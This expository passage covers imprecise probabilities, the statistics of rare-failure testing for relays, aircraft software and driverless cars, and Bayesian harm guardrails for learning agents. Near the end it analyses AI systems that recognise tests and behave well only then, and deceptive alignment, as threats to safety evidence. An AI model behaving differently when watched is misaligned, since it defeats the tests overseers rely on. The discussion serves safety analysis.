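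Walley's buying prices have to satisfy three conditions. The price of a gamble must be at least the smallest amount it can return. The price of two gambles together must be at least the sum of their separate prices. Doubling the stakes must double the price. It is a theorem that prices satisfy these conditions if and only if they are the worst-case expectations over some credal set, meaning a set of probability distributions. Different sets can produce the same prices for bets on events, so those prices do not always determine the set.

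Lower expectations are useful when harms differ in size, because they let an engineer bound the expected damage as well as the probability of an accident. Sometimes the engineer has only the lower probability of each event and not the set itself. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) gives a formula for this case that integrates the lower probabilities. The result is never above the true worst-case expectation, and equals it for many common kinds of set.

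### The probability margin

Let $H$ be the harmful event and $t$ the highest acceptable probability. If $\overline{P}(H) \le t$, then

$$p(H) \le \overline{P}(H) \le t \quad \text{for every } p \in \mathcal{C}.$$

The proof follows from the definition of a maximum. If the true distribution is anywhere in the set, the probability of harm is at most $t$, even if we don't know which distribution is the true one. Computing $\overline{P}(H)$ is usually the hard part, especially when a system takes many steps and each transition probability is known only to within an interval, as in an interval Markov decision process.

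The *probability margin* is the threshold minus the upper probability, $t - \overline{P}(H)$. For the heater it is 0.001 − 0.00073 = 0.00027. With the wider set that includes a welding probability of one in 5 million, it is −0.00046. The evidence behind the wider set leaves open whether the heater is too dangerous. Proving that it is would require a lower probability above 0.001, not just a negative margin, and the heater's lower probability is only about 0.00007.

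A positive margin also gives some protection against a slightly wrong set. Suppose the true distribution is outside the set, but some member of the set gives every event a probability within $\delta$ of its true probability. The true probability of harm is then at most $\overline{P}(H) + \delta$, so the claim still holds if $\delta$ is no larger than the margin. The heater's margin of 0.00027 covers errors of this kind up to that size, but it is far too small to cover a 1% chance that the set is completely wrong.

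### Two safeguards

Suppose a heater has two cut-outs and boils only if both fail in the same year. Each fails with probability at most 0.01. If the failures are independent, both occur with probability at most 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The margin below the 0.001 limit is then 0.0009.

Now suppose the engineer has tested each cut-out by itself and knows nothing about how their failures are related. If event $X$ has probability $a$ and event $Y$ has probability $b$, the probability that both happen satisfies

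$$\max(0,\, a + b - 1) \le p(X \cap Y) \le \min(a, b).$$

These are the *Fréchet bounds*, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. The upper bound holds because two events can't happen together more often than the less likely one happens. For the cut-outs it is 0.01, a hundred times the probability if failures are independent, and the margin falls to −0.009. The engineer can't lower this bound without more evidence, because the true probability could be that high. For example, both cut-outs might be in a basement that floods one year in a hundred, and might fail only then. Adding eight more cut-outs in the same basement would leave the bound at 0.01, whereas the probability that ten independent cut-outs all fail would be $10^{-20}$.

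The engineer doesn't have to prove independence to meet the limit. Since $p(X \cap Y) = p(X)\,p(Y \mid X)$, the engineer only needs to show that the second cut-out fails at most one time in ten *when the first has failed*. This requirement is modest, but testing the cut-outs separately provides no evidence for it. Someone has to examine what the two cut-outs share, such as a power supply, a supplier or a maintenance crew.

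Unknown dependence matters much less when a single failure is enough to cause harm. The yearly bound on the relay is a sum of 7,300 small probabilities, and it holds whether or not one switching operation affects the next. For two cut-outs that must both work, adding their failure probabilities shows that the chance of at least one failing is at most 0.02, compared with 0.0199 if the failures are independent.

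Walley uses the term *natural extension* for working out the tightest bounds that a set of judgements implies. He described it as "the basic constructive step in statistical reasoning" (quoted in lecture slides from NC State University, 2022). With two cut-outs there are four possible outcomes, so a distribution is four non-negative numbers that add up to 1. What the engineer knows about each cut-out restricts certain sums of these numbers. Standard linear programming then finds the largest possible probability that both fail. Independence is harder to include because it requires the product of two of the numbers to equal the product of the other two. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, draw the possible distributions as a tetrahedron in which the independent ones form a saddle-shaped surface.

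### Ranges that never narrow

A set that contains every distribution is certain to contain the true one, but the only conclusion it supports is that the probability of harm is between 0 and 1. Evidence may not help either. Suppose a relay comes from the first or the second of the two factories described earlier, and a laboratory test gives a result that is 1,000 times as likely for a relay from the first. If the prior probability of the first factory is $q$, Bayes' rule changes it to

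$$\frac{1000\,q}{1000\,q + (1 - q)}.$$

When $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the result, because a prior of 0 stays at 0 and some prior leads to every other value. No finite amount of such evidence can narrow the range.

Walley accepted this. He thought complete ignorance was a trivial state and that nobody should expect useful conclusions from it, but he noted that priors close to complete ignorance can still learn. If $q$ is between 0.01 and 0.99, the same test result moves the range to between 0.91 and 0.99999. The worst-case yearly risk of boiling falls from about 0.0014, which is above the 0.001 limit, to about 0.0002, which is below it. The proof now depends on the judgement that the first factory had a probability of at least 0.01, though this assumes less than choosing one exact value would. Reliability testers face a similar choice when they put a prior on a failure rate.

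Another proposal is to discard any prior under which the observed evidence was extremely unlikely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet worked out exactly how this rule would operate.

### News that widens the range

Learning something can also make a range wider, which the literature calls *dilation*. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin that lands heads with unknown probability $\beta$. You don't see either coin, but you hear that they match. Both coins land heads with probability $\beta/2$ and both land tails with probability $(1-\beta)/2$, so a match has probability 1/2. Therefore

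$$p(\text{fair coin heads} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{\beta/2}{1/2} = \beta.$$

Since $\beta$ could be anything, the fair coin's probability of heads has gone from exactly 1/2 to anywhere in [0, 1]. Hearing that the coins differ would have made it $1 - \beta$, which could also be anywhere in [0, 1], so either report leaves you unable to narrow the probability at all, even though you knew the coin was fair.

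The philosopher Roger White considered this a decisive objection to imprecise probabilities. He argued that you should not learn anything about a fair coin by comparing it with a coin you know nothing about. And if you know that your range will be [0, 1] whatever you hear, it is odd to start at 1/2. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise probabilities, replied that the report is relevant. If the second coin nearly always lands heads, a match is strong evidence that the fair coin landed heads too. The report is irrelevant only if $\beta$ is exactly 1/2, which nobody has any reason to assume. Pedersen and Wheeler think each is half right. Dilation can't occur if every distribution in the set makes the report independent of the fair coin, so they think White and Joyce disagree about which set fits the story. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*,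 explore avoiding dilation by changing the updating rule or by excluding the sets that produce it.

Each value of $\beta$ leads to an ordinary update, so I don't think dilation is an error in the arithmetic.

If $\beta = 0.9$, for instance, the fair coin's probability of heads becomes 0.9 after a match and 0.1 after a mismatch, which average to 1/2. Over many repetitions the fair coin still lands heads half the time, whatever $\beta$ is. The evidence never supported the stronger claim that it lands heads half the time *among the matches*.

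The probability range for the second cut-out dilates in the same way. Suppose each cut-out fails with probability 0.01 and their dependence is unknown. If an inspector reports that the first has failed, the second's probability of failure can be anything from 0 to 1. If the first is fine, the range is 0 to 0.0101, which is also wider than the single value 0.01. An operator whose licence required the upper bound to be at most 0.01 would lose it after either report, and so would have a reason to refuse even a free inspection. A regulator can remove this incentive by applying the limit to the operator's whole plan, as judged before the inspection. An inspection cannot make the best available plan worse, because the operator could always plan to ignore the result.

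### When the true distribution is outside the set

Every guarantee of this kind assumes that the true distribution is in the set, or at least within the margin of it. Singh and colleagues state this assumption when they define credal sets, but it can be hard to justify in machine learning. Researchers often build the set from the outputs of several trained predictors, as Chau and colleagues describe, and take the lowest and highest probabilities they give. This range measures how much the predictors disagree. If five networks have all learned to drive only on dry roads, their predictions of braking distances on ice may agree closely and all be wrong.

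It is also difficult to reward people or programs for reporting honest ranges. Under some scoring rules for single probabilities, forecasters expect their best score only when they report what they believe. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no rule giving a single numerical score has this property for imprecise forecasts. A regulator who pays for narrow ranges may therefore get ranges that are too narrow.

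### Averaging over the uncertainty

A precise Bayesian would average over the set, as the relay buyer with warehouse records did, giving each distribution a weight $\mu(p)$:

$$p^*(H) = \sum_{p} \mu(p)\,p(H).$$

Suppose two theories describe how the alloy in a relay ages. Under one, a heater boils with probability 0.0001 a year, and under the other, with probability 0.002. An engineer gives the second theory a weight of 1%. The weighted average is about 0.00012, so the heater easily meets the 0.001 limit, but the upper probability is 0.002, so the heater fails the worst-case test. A Bayesian can reasonably object that this test rejects a useful heater because of one unlikely theory.

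The reply is that a worst-case claim needs no weights, and nobody measured the 1% weight given to the second theory. If a million homes have heaters with this alloy, the average implies about 120 accidents a year, but there will be about 100 if the first theory is right and 2,000 if the second is. A proof about the average establishes that the *expected* number is acceptable to anyone who shares the weights. A proof about the upper probability would establish that the number is acceptable under either theory. It would also satisfy any Bayesian who gives weight only to theories in the set, since no average can exceed the maximum. The two sides disagree about a system only when its upper probability is above the limit and its average is below.

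Jon Williamson, a philosopher who favours precise probabilities, asks why uncertainty about probabilities should stop at a set. If nobody knows the right number, perhaps nobody knows the right set either, and we need a set of sets. This regress is harmless for a worst-case bound, because the maximum over several sets is the maximum over their union. But someone still has to decide which distributions to leave out, and that decision can matter as much as a choice of weights.

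Adam Elga argued in 2010 that imprecise probabilities also lead to foolish decisions. Suppose you can take two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Each bet has a worst-case expectation of −£10, so a cautious person who judges them separately might refuse both, even though taking both guarantees a profit of £5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers answered that some decision rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. His example is a good reason to apply worst-case reasoning to a whole plan instead of to each decision separately, but it does not affect the proof that a bound below the limit holds for every member of a set.

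Averaging can also mislead when the weights aren't based on real information. Suppose a car's sensor measures how far a pedestrian is from the middle of the car's path, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 metres. The path is 2 metres wide. A Bayesian who starts with equal weight on every position will conclude, whatever the reading, that the pedestrian is outside the path with probability at least 92%, even if the pedestrian is directly in front of the car. With a standard deviation of 100 metres, the figure rises to 99%.

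This is an instance of a theorem by Michael Balch and colleagues, which Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, reviews. Take any method that turns data $Z$ into a continuous probability distribution $Q_Z$ over an unknown quantity $\theta$. For any $\alpha$ and $\tau$ between 0 and 1, there is a hypothesis $H$ for which

$$\sup_{\theta \notin H} P_\theta\{Q_Z(H) > 1 - \alpha\} > \tau.$$

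For any choice of prior, there is a hypothesis that can be false and still get a probability above $1 - \alpha$ more than a fraction $\tau$ of the time. Martin's alternative produces upper and lower probabilities, and tests based on them provably keep to their stated error rates if the statistical model is right.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is enough to show the difference in the car example. The reading is within 19.6 metres of the pedestrian's true position 95% of the time, wherever the pedestrian is. If the car treats its path as clear only when the reading is more than 20.6 metres from the middle, it will ignore a pedestrian in its path at most 5% of the time. The Bayesian's 92% is also correct, but as an average over pedestrians scattered evenly across a wide area, most of them nowhere near the car. The 20.6-metre rule protects a pedestrian in the road, but it also makes the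 car stop for many pedestrians who are not in its path.

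## What testing can show about small probabilities

In the heater example, the manufacturer claimed that a relay's contacts weld at most once in 10 million switching operations. An engineer could estimate this rate by switching relays on and off and counting the failures. When failures are this rare, most tests end without any, so the engineer has to work out what a test without failures shows about the rate.

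### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. We can ask how large $p$ would have to be for a clean run to have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Rearranging gives the *rule of three*: after $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about $3/n$.

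A bound of one in 10 million therefore requires 30 million switching operations without a weld. A house heater would take about 4,100 years to reach that number, but a test bench that switches a relay once a second would reach it in less than a year. Engineers can't speed up tests of a flight computer in the same way, because it already works continuously. To show that it fails at most once in a billion hours, they need about three billion failure-free hours, which would take 340,000 years with one computer or 34 years with 10,000 running at once.

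The 95% means that if the true failure probability is above the bound, a test of this length has less than a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. It does not mean that this particular relay has a 95% chance of being good enough. Calculating that chance would require a prior. Raising the standard to 99% changes the 3 to 4.6, and a single failure during a test at the 95% standard changes it to 4.7.

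### A million years of testing

Some critical equipment in airliners is required to fail no more than once in a billion hours on average. Even this low rate matters across a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a given critical system, and each aircraft has many of these systems.

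In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system that fails with probability $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

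Even when programmers fix the faults they find, testing a program until it reaches the target can take too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to show up.

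Littlewood and Strigini came to much the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. They considered an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate $\lambda$. After $T$ hours without a failure, this observer's probability density for $\lambda$ is $Te^{-\lambda T}$, so the probability of surviving another $h$ hours is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda h}\, T e^{-\lambda T}\, d\lambda = \frac{T}{T+h}.$$

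This equals 1/2 when $h = T$. After a thousand hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another thousand without one, but very little reason to expect a million. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours therefore needs to be fairly confident of the million before testing begins.

The developer's record could support such a belief, but it doesn't help much. Suppose a company has used the same method on ten systems and all ten met their targets. For someone who began with no view about the method, the probability that the eleventh will succeed is 11/12. That leaves a 1/12 chance that it will miss its target, by an unknown amount.

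Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the smallest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can pay for. They denied that their 1993 paper had set a fixed limit, such as $10^{-4}$, as other writers had claimed. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests practical, and the weak points were now the simulator and the *test oracle*, the program that decides whether each output is correct. If an oracle misses half of all failures, $n$ tests with no detected failures support a bound of only $6/n$.

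### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same arithmetic to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The required mileage is much higher for more precise claims and lower for claims about more common events.

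| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula. It matters most for a fleet so much safer than human drivers that only a few deaths would occur in the test.

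Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could drive enough miles to demonstrate that the cars were safe before putting them on sale. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The cars were carrying the public for most of those miles, so the demonstration has taken place during use rather than before it.

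The total is almost exactly the RAND figure. If nobody had died, the upper bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. But in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died when another car hit him, as tucson.com reports in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The RAND benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault, so this one counts. One death raises the bound to about 1.75 per 100 million miles, and the fleet would need about 435 million miles to bring it down to 1.09. Any further death would increase the mileage needed. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it has too few miles.

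The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, an 82% reduction. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, it reports 55 fewer, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The 95% upper bound on those three is about eight, so luck alone can't explain the difference.

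The 58 is the less certain of the two numbers because it comes from Waymo's own model of how people drive on the same streets. For injury crashes in general, the model includes a 32% correction for those that drivers never report. Without that correction, the reduction would still be roughly three quarters. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison leaves out motorways, covers places with almost no snow and cannot fully allow for the time of day.

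An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, though, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The institute's president, David Harkey, said that current data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

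### Starting from part of a prior

The rule of three doesn't use anything a company learned before the test, including years of simulation and any proofs about the car's emergency braking. Bayesian inference can use this knowledge, but it usually requires a prior that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of that prior, which people often choose for mathematical convenience. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports.

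In their example, the assessor is 90% confident before any road test that the car kills at most $\epsilon = 1.09 \times 10^{-10}$ people per mile, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. The assessor also accepts that no car can do better than $10^{-15}$, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. Infinitely many priors fit these two statements, and these priors form a set of probabilities of the kind discussed in the previous section. The goal is to show that the car is no worse than a human driver, meaning that its rate is at most $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$.

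The next step is to find the prior that makes $n$ clean miles least convincing. The 90% can lie anywhere between $10^{-15}$ and $\epsilon$. A clean record is more likely at lower rates, so the worst choice is to put all of the 90% at $\epsilon$, where a clean record increases its weight least. The remaining 10% must lie above $\epsilon$. The worst place for it is just above $p$, where the claim is false but a clean record is still fairly likely. Putting any of it below $p$ would help the claim, and the clean miles would quickly rule out any put far above $p$.

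Bayes' rule with this two-point prior gives a lower limit on the assessor's final confidence, whichever prior in the set is right:

$$P(\text{rate} \le p \mid n \text{ clean miles}) \;\ge\; \frac{0.9\,(1-\epsilon)^n}{0.9\,(1-\epsilon)^n + 0.1\,(1-p)^n}.$$

The right-hand side reaches 95% when $n$ is 69 million, a quarter of the RAND figure. The assessor needs fewer miles because they began with odds of 9 to 1 and need 19 to 1, so the miles only have to slightly more than double the odds. An assessor who begins with 10% confidence in the same target needs 476 million miles, well above the RAND figure.

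After a death, the worst place for the 90% becomes $10^{-15}$, because a car that good would almost never kill anyone and the death counts heavily against it. With one death, the formula of Zhao and colleagues requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. Much of the increase comes from setting the floor at $10^{-15}$. With a floor of $10^{-11}$, the requirement would be about 710 million miles.

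Which prior is worst also depends on the question. The prior that gives the least confidence in a bound will give too low a figure if it is used to predict the average number of deaths.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less driving on real roads. This fits the example, where the reduction comes entirely from the initial 90%, which somebody has to justify. Zhao and colleagues would base it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on how often similar verified systems later turned out to be fault-free. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting such records, including how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

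### Provable probabilistic safety

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining proof and testing for AI systems with physical bodies, such as cars and household robots. It drops the goal of proving such a system safe in every scenario, because the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, and the time needed to verify a neural network may grow exponentially with its size. Simplifying the problem makes the proof feasible, but often so cautious that the system becomes useless.

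Their alternative is to prove that the average risk is below a threshold $t$. Let $P$ be the distribution of scenarios the system will meet, and let $f(s)$ be 1 if the system fails in scenario $s$ and 0 otherwise. The goal is

$$E_{s \sim P}[f(s)] < t.$$

Engineers would first use formal verification on a limited region of scenarios, for instance those where all the other road users obey the rules. They would then sample scenarios outside the region, run the system in each and count the failures. The observed failure rate is not yet a bound, because three errors can make the true risk higher:

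$$\text{observed rate} + \text{behaviour error} + \text{sampling error} + \text{scenario error} < t.$$

The behaviour error arises if the system acts differently in the test than on the road. The sampling error comes from running a finite number of scenarios, and the scenario error comes from drawing those scenarios from a model of traffic instead of real traffic.

When failures are rare, the sampling error is very large relative to the risk unless testers run very many scenarios. With independent samples, estimating a failure probability $p$ to within about 10% takes roughly $100/p$ scenarios. Researchers call this difficulty the *curse of rarity*. One remedy they recommend is *importance sampling*, in which testers run dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in reality, then give each one less weight in the estimate to correct for this.

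Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in one scenario out of 100,000. The car hits the pedestrian in 1% of those cases and never fails otherwise. The car's true failure probability is one in 10 million, and ordinary sampling would need about a billion scenarios to estimate it to within 10%. If the testers put the pedestrian in half of the scenarios, 20,000 scenarios will produce about 100 collisions. Each collision gets a weight of 1/50,000 to correct for the extra pedestrians, and the estimate is again one in 10 million, with an error of about 10%.

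This cuts the work by a factor of 50,000, but the weight depends on the figure of one in 100,000. If pedestrians step out three times as often as that, the true risk is three times the estimate, and further runs will not reveal the error. A hazard missing from the traffic model never appears in a sample. By the rule of three, ruling out a missing hazard more frequent than one in 10 million takes about 30 million recorded scenarios. Ordinary cars can record many of these scenarios more cheaply than a driverless test fleet, but people may behave differently around a car without a driver.

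He and colleagues argue that approaches relying on explicit models of the environment, including much of the guaranteed safe AI framework, produce bounds too loose to be useful. Learning the distribution from data may well give tighter bounds, but the learned distribution is then the world model, and someone has to bound its error. He and colleagues suggest using the largest gap between the real and modelled distributions for this, and leave tighter methods to future research. Their paper is a roadmap and does not give a finished bound for any particular car.

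### When use stops resembling the test

A test without failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for conditions like those of the test. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. Waymo's figures exclude motorways, so they give no direct estimate of the risk there. In May 2026 the company paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although federal data showed no Waymo incidents connected with motorway construction in Phoenix.

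Software updates raise the same problem, because a fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. Zhao and colleagues considered a case in which the old version drove the 69 million miles without a death. If the company is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million miles without a death of its own. If the company is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. In the worst case, the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is slightly too dangerous, which the old version's record cannot rule out. Waymo added 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, 19 million miles would take about five weeks and 170 million about ten months, with no further updates in the meantime.

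Attackers, as in the DNA synthesiser example, trigger rare failures deliberately. If a camera system misreads a pattern that appears in one image in a trillion, three billion random test images will almost certainly not include it, but someone who prints the pattern on road signs can make the system fail nearly every time. He and colleagues exclude hardware and software attacks from their proposal, though they acknowledge that AI models remain vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them.

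If a dangerous system can always recognise a test and behave well during it, it is as certain to pass as a safe one, so a clean result should not change anyone's opinion of whether the system is safe. Partial recognition also weakens the evidence. If a system recognises 99% of its test hours, only the other 1% are informative. Three billion clean hours then count as 30 million, and the bound rises from one in a billion per hour to one in 10 million. The testers cannot work out the percentage from the results, because a clean record looks the same whatever the percentage is.

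He and colleagues briefly mention *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' aims during training but pursues others later. In their scheme it would be part of the behaviour error. The methods they suggest for measuring that error mostly concern how faithful a simulator is, which would not reveal a system that behaves differently when it detects that it is in a simulator. Records from ordinary use, like Waymo's, avoid this difficulty because there is no separate test to recognise. But they accumulate only after the public has been exposed to the risk, and they cannot show whether a system would change its behaviour in circumstances that have not yet occurred.

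## Bounds for systems that learn their model

Before a heater goes on sale, an engineer can write down a range for the probability that its relay will weld shut. A household robot has to learn how each home works after it arrives, so its world model changes with every observation and may be wrong at any moment. Two groups have proved theorems about such systems. In the work of Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, the system keeps a list of complete theories of the world and acts on the most worrying one that is still plausible. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel use hypotheses that describe only part of the world, because they doubt that the list would ever include a complete and correct theory.

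### A committee with one correct member

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories that all fit the data equally well. One is correct, but nobody knows which. Before each action, every theory gives an estimate of the probability that the action will cause harm. The average of these estimates can be low even when the correct theory's estimate is high, but the highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct theory's.

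Some theories fit the data better than others, and one absurd theory that predicts disaster from every action would stop the system from doing anything. Bengio and colleagues therefore take account of each theory's posterior probability. They propose a *guardrail*, a program that computes an upper bound on the probability of harm before each action and blocks the action if the bound is too high. The guardrail only has to assess the proposed action, not every input the system might receive.

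Their first theorem is about independent data. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $D$ the data so far, $x$ the proposed action in its context, and $H$ the event of harm. The theorem assumes that the list of theories is finite or countably infinite, that no two theories on it are the same distribution, that $\tau^*$ is on the list with a prior above zero, and that the observations are independent draws from $\tau^*$. The guardrail finds the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product $P(\tau \mid D)\,P(H \mid x, \tau, D)$. With probability 1, there is some number $N$ such that after $N$ observations

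$$P(H \mid x, \tau^*, D) \le P(H \mid x, \tilde\tau, D).$$

The proof relies on the true theory $\tau^*$ having the largest posterior once there is enough data. The product of posterior and probability of harm is at least as large for $\tilde\tau$ as for $\tau^*$. Since the posterior of $\tilde\tau$ is no larger, the probability of harm under $\tilde\tau$ must be at least as large as under $\tau^*$.

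Suppose three theories have posteriors of 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01, and put the probability that an action causes harm at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2. The products are 0.00069, 0.003 and 0.002. The guardrail uses the second theory, which has the largest product, so its bound is 0.01. This is ten times the real risk if the first theory is true. If the third is true, the real risk is 20 times the bound, which is possible because there have been too few observations for the theorem to apply. Nobody can tell from the data whether the number of observations has passed $N$, so this is a guarantee about limiting behaviour.

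### A bound that holds from the first step

A robot's observations are not independent, since they depend on what it did earlier. In the second theorem each theory assigns probabilities to whole sequences of observations. The list must still be countable and the true theory must still have a positive prior, but duplicates no longer matter. (There is also a technical condition on the space of observations, which any countable set meets.) The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Call the set of theories it keeps $K_\alpha$. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

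$$P(H_t \mid x_t, \tau^*, D_t) \le \max_{\tau \in K_\alpha} P(H_t \mid x_t, \tau, D_t)$$

at every time $t$ and for every action $x_t$.

The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, which never rises on average. Suppose a coin is fair, and the only rival theory gives heads a probability of 0.9. Both theories start at 1/2, so the reciprocal starts at 2. Heads would raise it to 2.8 and tails would lower it to 1.2, which average to 2. By Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, a nonnegative quantity that never rises on average has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. The true theory's posterior therefore has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever falling below $\delta$ times its prior. As long as the posterior stays above that level, the guardrail keeps the true theory.

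This guarantee covers the whole trajectory, but it requires a very small $\alpha$. If the true theory has a prior of one in 1,000 and the designer wants 99% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below one in 100,000. Any theory with a posterior above that can then block an action by itself. The designer also doesn't know which theory is true, so doesn't know its prior. With the same $\alpha$, the chance of failure could be as high as 10% if the prior is one in 10,000, and there is no guarantee if the prior is one in 100,000.

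The guardrail can also account for tampering with the data. Suppose one theory defines harm as a person getting hurt, and another defines it as a sensor *recording* that a person got hurt. While the sensor works, both theories predict the same data, so evidence cannot distinguish them. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail will very probably keep both. If the first theory also counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with it.

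### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated *bandit*, a problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees the reward from each choice. There were ten arms, each with a random subset of ten possible features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features were worth a point, and each reward was the arm's total points plus random noise. Each of the 1,024 possible lists was a theory, and all were equally likely at the start. A game lasted up to 25 turns, but if a reward exceeded a threshold, set at roughly the best arm's average reward, the bandit exploded and the game ended. The agent preferred arms that it expected to give high rewards, so its goal conflicted with its safety.

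The ideal guardrail in the comparison used the true theory. Over 10,000 games, it had almost no explosions when it allowed only very small risks, but many when it allowed risks of up to 10% per turn. Even with accurate estimates, a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of an explosion, so the limit on each action has to be far stricter than the limit on the whole run.

The guardrail from the second theorem blocked almost every action when $\alpha$ was near 0, so explosions were rare but scores were low. It blocked very little when $\alpha$ was near 1, and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it did about as well as a simple guardrail that averages the theories' estimates, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. The guardrail from the first theorem was about as cautious as the second with a low $\alpha$, although the game violates that theorem's assumption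 of independent data.

Each theory's prior was 1/1,024, so 95% confidence needs an $\alpha$ below 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. The guarantee therefore covers only the most cautious values of $\alpha$. In a separate test with no blocking, larger values gave estimates above the true risk much more often than the theorem requires, but mainly for the safer actions. When the true risk was 50%, a large $\alpha$ usually gave too low an estimate. The results show no clear case of a guardrail that has the guarantee and also lets the agent play well.

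### Whether the premise assumes the conclusion

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an essay about the paper, accepts both theorems but questions their shared premise that the true theory is on the list and has a positive prior. Learning theorists call this premise *realizability*. The essay argues that confirming it for a system that works everywhere would require checking that the system's world model is adequate, which was the original safety problem. It adds that if the premise fails, the guarantee no longer applies, even approximately.

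The charge of circularity is too strong for narrow tasks. An engineer may have good evidence that a relay came from one of two factories without knowing which. Given that evidence, the theorem provides a bound that holds while the system is still learning which factory it was. For a system that acts in the open world, though, the essay is right that most of the difficulty is in the premise.

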